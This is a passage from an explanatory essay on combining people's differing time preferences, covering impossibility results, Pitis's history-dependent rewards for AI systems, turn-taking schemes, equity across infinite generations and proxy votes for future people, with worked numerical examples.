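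- Each person discounts the future at a constant rate, and these rates differ.
- If everyone prefers one stream to another, the group does too.
- The group scores each stream with a smooth function, meaning one without sudden jumps or kinks.
- The group is time-consistent, so its ranking of two plans stays the same if both move later by the same amount.

Under these conditions, the group must follow the preferences of a single member, or of several members who all want the same thing. A group that gives weight to the preferences of people with different discount factors will be inconsistent over time. The theorem doesn't apply if everyone is equally patient.

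Using the average discount factor, 0.7, makes the group consistent, but it can lead the group to choose a plan that both members like less than the alternative. Suppose the group can have either 20 units in each of three years, or 24.7 in the first year, 6 in the second and 30 in the third, and that neither member discounts the first year. The patient member values the uneven plan at 54.4 and the even one at 54.2. The impatient member values them at 35.2 and 35. But with a factor of 0.7, the uneven plan scores 43.6 and the even one 43.8, so the group chooses the even plan.

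Voting doesn't solve it either. One might expect the voter with the middle discount factor to decide, but Jackson and Yariv showed that majorities can go round in circles. With numbers filled in, their example has three plans and three voters:

| Benefits in years 1, 2 and 3 | Voter who cares only about year 1 | Voter with a factor of 0.5 | Voter who doesn't discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
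| Plan B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Plan C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two of the three voters prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner.

### Letting influence shift over time

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, found a way to avoid this result. They point out that Jackson and Yariv also required the group to judge the future in the same way every year. If the group drops that requirement, it can keep to its plans by changing how much weight each member gets:

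weight of member i in year t = wᵢβᵢᵗ / (w₁β₁ᵗ + w₂β₂ᵗ + …)

Here w is a member's starting weight and β is now that member's discount factor. In the group of two, the patient member starts with half the weight and has 64% after one year, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. In year 5 the group now values the 10 units at 10 and the 13 units at 11.4, so it waits as planned, but by then the impatient member has almost no say.

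Jackson and Yariv had also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three-quarters favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and less than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal reply that participants made each choice only once. To find out whether people keep to a plan, an experimenter would have to ask them again later.

Pitis (2023) reached a similar result for AI systems in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Developers usually define a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis proved that such a reward can't consistently combine goals with different discount factors, and proposed one that also depends on history. At each step, the system multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. This requires only one extra number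 per goal, but it shifts influence to the more patient goals, as Millner and Heal's formula does.

Pitis illustrates the problem using a person who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Playing forever has a total value of 1, working forever 3, and playing once before working forever 3.2, so the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the calculation is the same tomorrow, so the person puts off work again and ends up playing forever, the worst of the three. A system whose reward depends on history plays once and then works.

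This is useful for a system that serves the same people throughout. It is more worrying over several generations, because the people present at the start determine how much influence everyone has later. Pitis calls this a "first period dictatorship" and argues that people today shouldn't be bound by their ancestors' preferences.

Pitis therefore suggests "historical discounting", in which the system gradually replaces old weights with new ones. Suppose each period's weights are 90% inherited and 10% new, and the group of two as a whole uses the patient member's discount factor. The impatient member's share then settles at about 17% instead of falling towards zero.

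The founders may lose very little if their weights don't last forever. In one of Pitis's examples, people gradually come to value an occasional day of play. If the founders' weights are permanent, the system plays once and then always works, which is worth 3.200 to the founders. With 90% inherited weights, it plays once, works for 14 periods, and then plays in every tenth period. That is worth 3.105 to the founders, only 3% less, because they care little about the distant future. The method can't distinguish between people changing their minds freely and the system influencing them.

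Two examples from Millner and Heal suggest that whether a long-lived AI system should keep to its original plan depends on who is affected. In one, the twins Ada and Bertha each receive half of an inheritance. Ada spends hers, and ten years later a planner takes some of Bertha's savings to make their shares equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, who was there all along and kept to her plan.

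In the other example, a country finds enough oil to last for generations. The citizens who later decide how much to extract are not the ones who made the first plan. Millner and Heal expect each generation to follow its own judgment, though they don't claim that it should. For an AI system, this suggests keeping promises to people who have relied on them, such as a farmer who saved water in return for a larger share later. It gives much less reason to hold people born in 2060 to a plan made in 2026.

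### Taking turns

A system that makes many decisions doesn't have to find a compromise on each one. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose "temporal pluralism", in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. They judge how well it does this with a scheme that has three parts:

- A status function records how well things have gone for each person or group so far.
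- An aggregation function combines these records into one score.
- A filter decides at which moments to check the records.

In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. The status function counts how many times each friend has got their preferred kind of food, and the filter checks after every ten dinners. The aggregation function multiplies the counts together, so the score is zero if any friend has never got their choice.

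Suppose a system makes ten decisions for two groups that always disagree. It could alternate between them, or decide five times for group A and then five times for group B. The table shows each group's wins when the filter checks after every two decisions, with the product in brackets.

| After decision | Alternating (A–B) | Five in a row (A–B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1–1 (1) | 2–0 (0) |
| 4 | 2–2 (4) | 4–0 (0) |
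| 6 | 3–3 (9) | 5–1 (5) |
| 8 | 4–4 (16) | 5–3 (15) |
| 10 | 5–5 (25) | 5–5 (25) |

A single check at the end gives both arrangements the same score. But if the aggregation function multiplies the results of all five checks, alternating scores 14,400 and five in a row scores 0. Checking after every decision would be too strict, because one group has nothing after the first decision, so both arrangements would score 0.

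In a long-lived system, the checks need to come several times in a lifetime, because nobody can compensate people after they have died. If the town made one of these decisions every ten years, group B would wait half a century for its first win. Many of its original members would be dead by then, and their grandchildren might not share their views. The final score of 5–5 would be even between the groups but unfair to the people who had belonged to them.

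Turn-taking also works only if decisions can be reversed. If group A empties the aquifer on its first turn, group B's turns are worth little.

### Treating an endless line of generations equally

Many philosophers think people should count equally no matter when they live. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, wrote in 1928 that favouring one generation over another comes only from "the weakness of the imagination". Most people would agree that a change is an improvement if it makes one generation better off and none worse off. These two principles conflict if the future never ends.

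Suppose generations alternate forever between good lives (1) and bad ones (0):

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Now improve life for the second generation only:

1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

This change helps one generation and harms nobody. But the lines representing the two futures each contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so one can be rearranged into the other. If it makes no difference who lives when, the two futures are equally good despite the improvement.

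Economists therefore usually adopt a weaker requirement, which lets only a limited number of generations swap places at once. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that even with this weaker requirement, a complete ranking of endless futures can't respect both principles and also be continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) proved that no numerical scoring of these futures can respect both principles, even if it allows such jumps.

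Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that suitable rankings exist in theory. But Zame showed in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) that nobody can explicitly describe such a ranking, so a developer can't train a system on one. Zame also claimed that such a ranking would have to treat almost all pairs of futures as ties. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, found a counterexample to that claim but confirmed the main results.

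Every usable rule therefore lacks some desirable property. Discounting treats generations unequally. With a factor of 0.9 per generation, the first 44 generations have 99% of the total weight, however many come after them. Judging futures by their long-run average treats generations equally, but it ignores any improvement that reaches only the first thousand generations. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, requires that neither the present nor the future alone determines society's choices. Pitis describes this as giving weight to both the early generations and the long-run average.

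These results probably matter less for AI than their fame suggests. No AI system will run forever, and with any finite number of generations, a developer can add up everyone's welfare, which treats generations equally and counts every improvement. But even a finite future may contain far more people than are alive today. Jackson and Yariv's problem is more pressing because it can appear within a few years.

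### Eight billion voters and a hundred billion absent ones

Suppose 8 billion living people vote on a specification, and proxies cast one vote for each of 100 billion people expected to live later. The living would then have only 7.4% of the votes, so the proxies could outvote them by a wide margin even if the living all agreed.

Living people's share of the vote also depends on a forecast of how many people will live in the future. It would be 44% with 10 billion future people and 0.8% with a trillion. The proxies' votes are also less informative than their number suggests. If proxies cast 100 billion votes based on one prediction, a mistake in it affects every vote and can decide the result, whereas some mistakes would cancel out if those 100 billion people voted for themselves.

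There are three obvious ways to stop the living from being outvoted:

| Method | Example | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quota | Proxies for future people have 30% of the total vote | Equal weight for each person |
| Veto | Proxies can block a specification but can't pass one | The ability to act when the proxies are wrong |
| Discounting | A vote loses 2% of its weight for each year until the voter's birth | Equal treatment of generations |

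With a 30% quota, each future person's vote counts for about 3% of a living person's. The quota is simple and stays the same when someone revises a population forecast. But no principle determines whether it should be 30%, 10% or 60%. It can also give proxies more power than their share of the vote, because if they all vote the same way, they need the support of only about 29% of the living to win.

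Giving a proxy a veto avoids the need to count future people. A veto suits decisions that would be hard to undo, where blocking a change keeps options open. It is less useful when the existing arrangement is doing the damage. If the town's system is already pumping too fast, the proxy can stop the residents from making things worse but can't make them slow down. A mistaken proxy could also block a change that both living and future people would want.

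The result of discounting depends heavily on the factor chosen, even though discounting looks more principled than a quota. Suppose the 100 billion future people are born at an even rate over the next thousand years. The living then have 62% of the weighted vote with a yearly factor of 0.98, 45% with 0.99, and only 11% with 0.999. The living would also disagree about the right factor, so they would need a way to combine their views on it before they could vote on anything else.

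With an annual discount factor of 0.98, someone born in 2126 has about 13% of a vote in a ballot held in 2026. If the decision can safely wait until that person is an adult, they can cast a full vote themselves, and nobody has to guess what they would have wanted.
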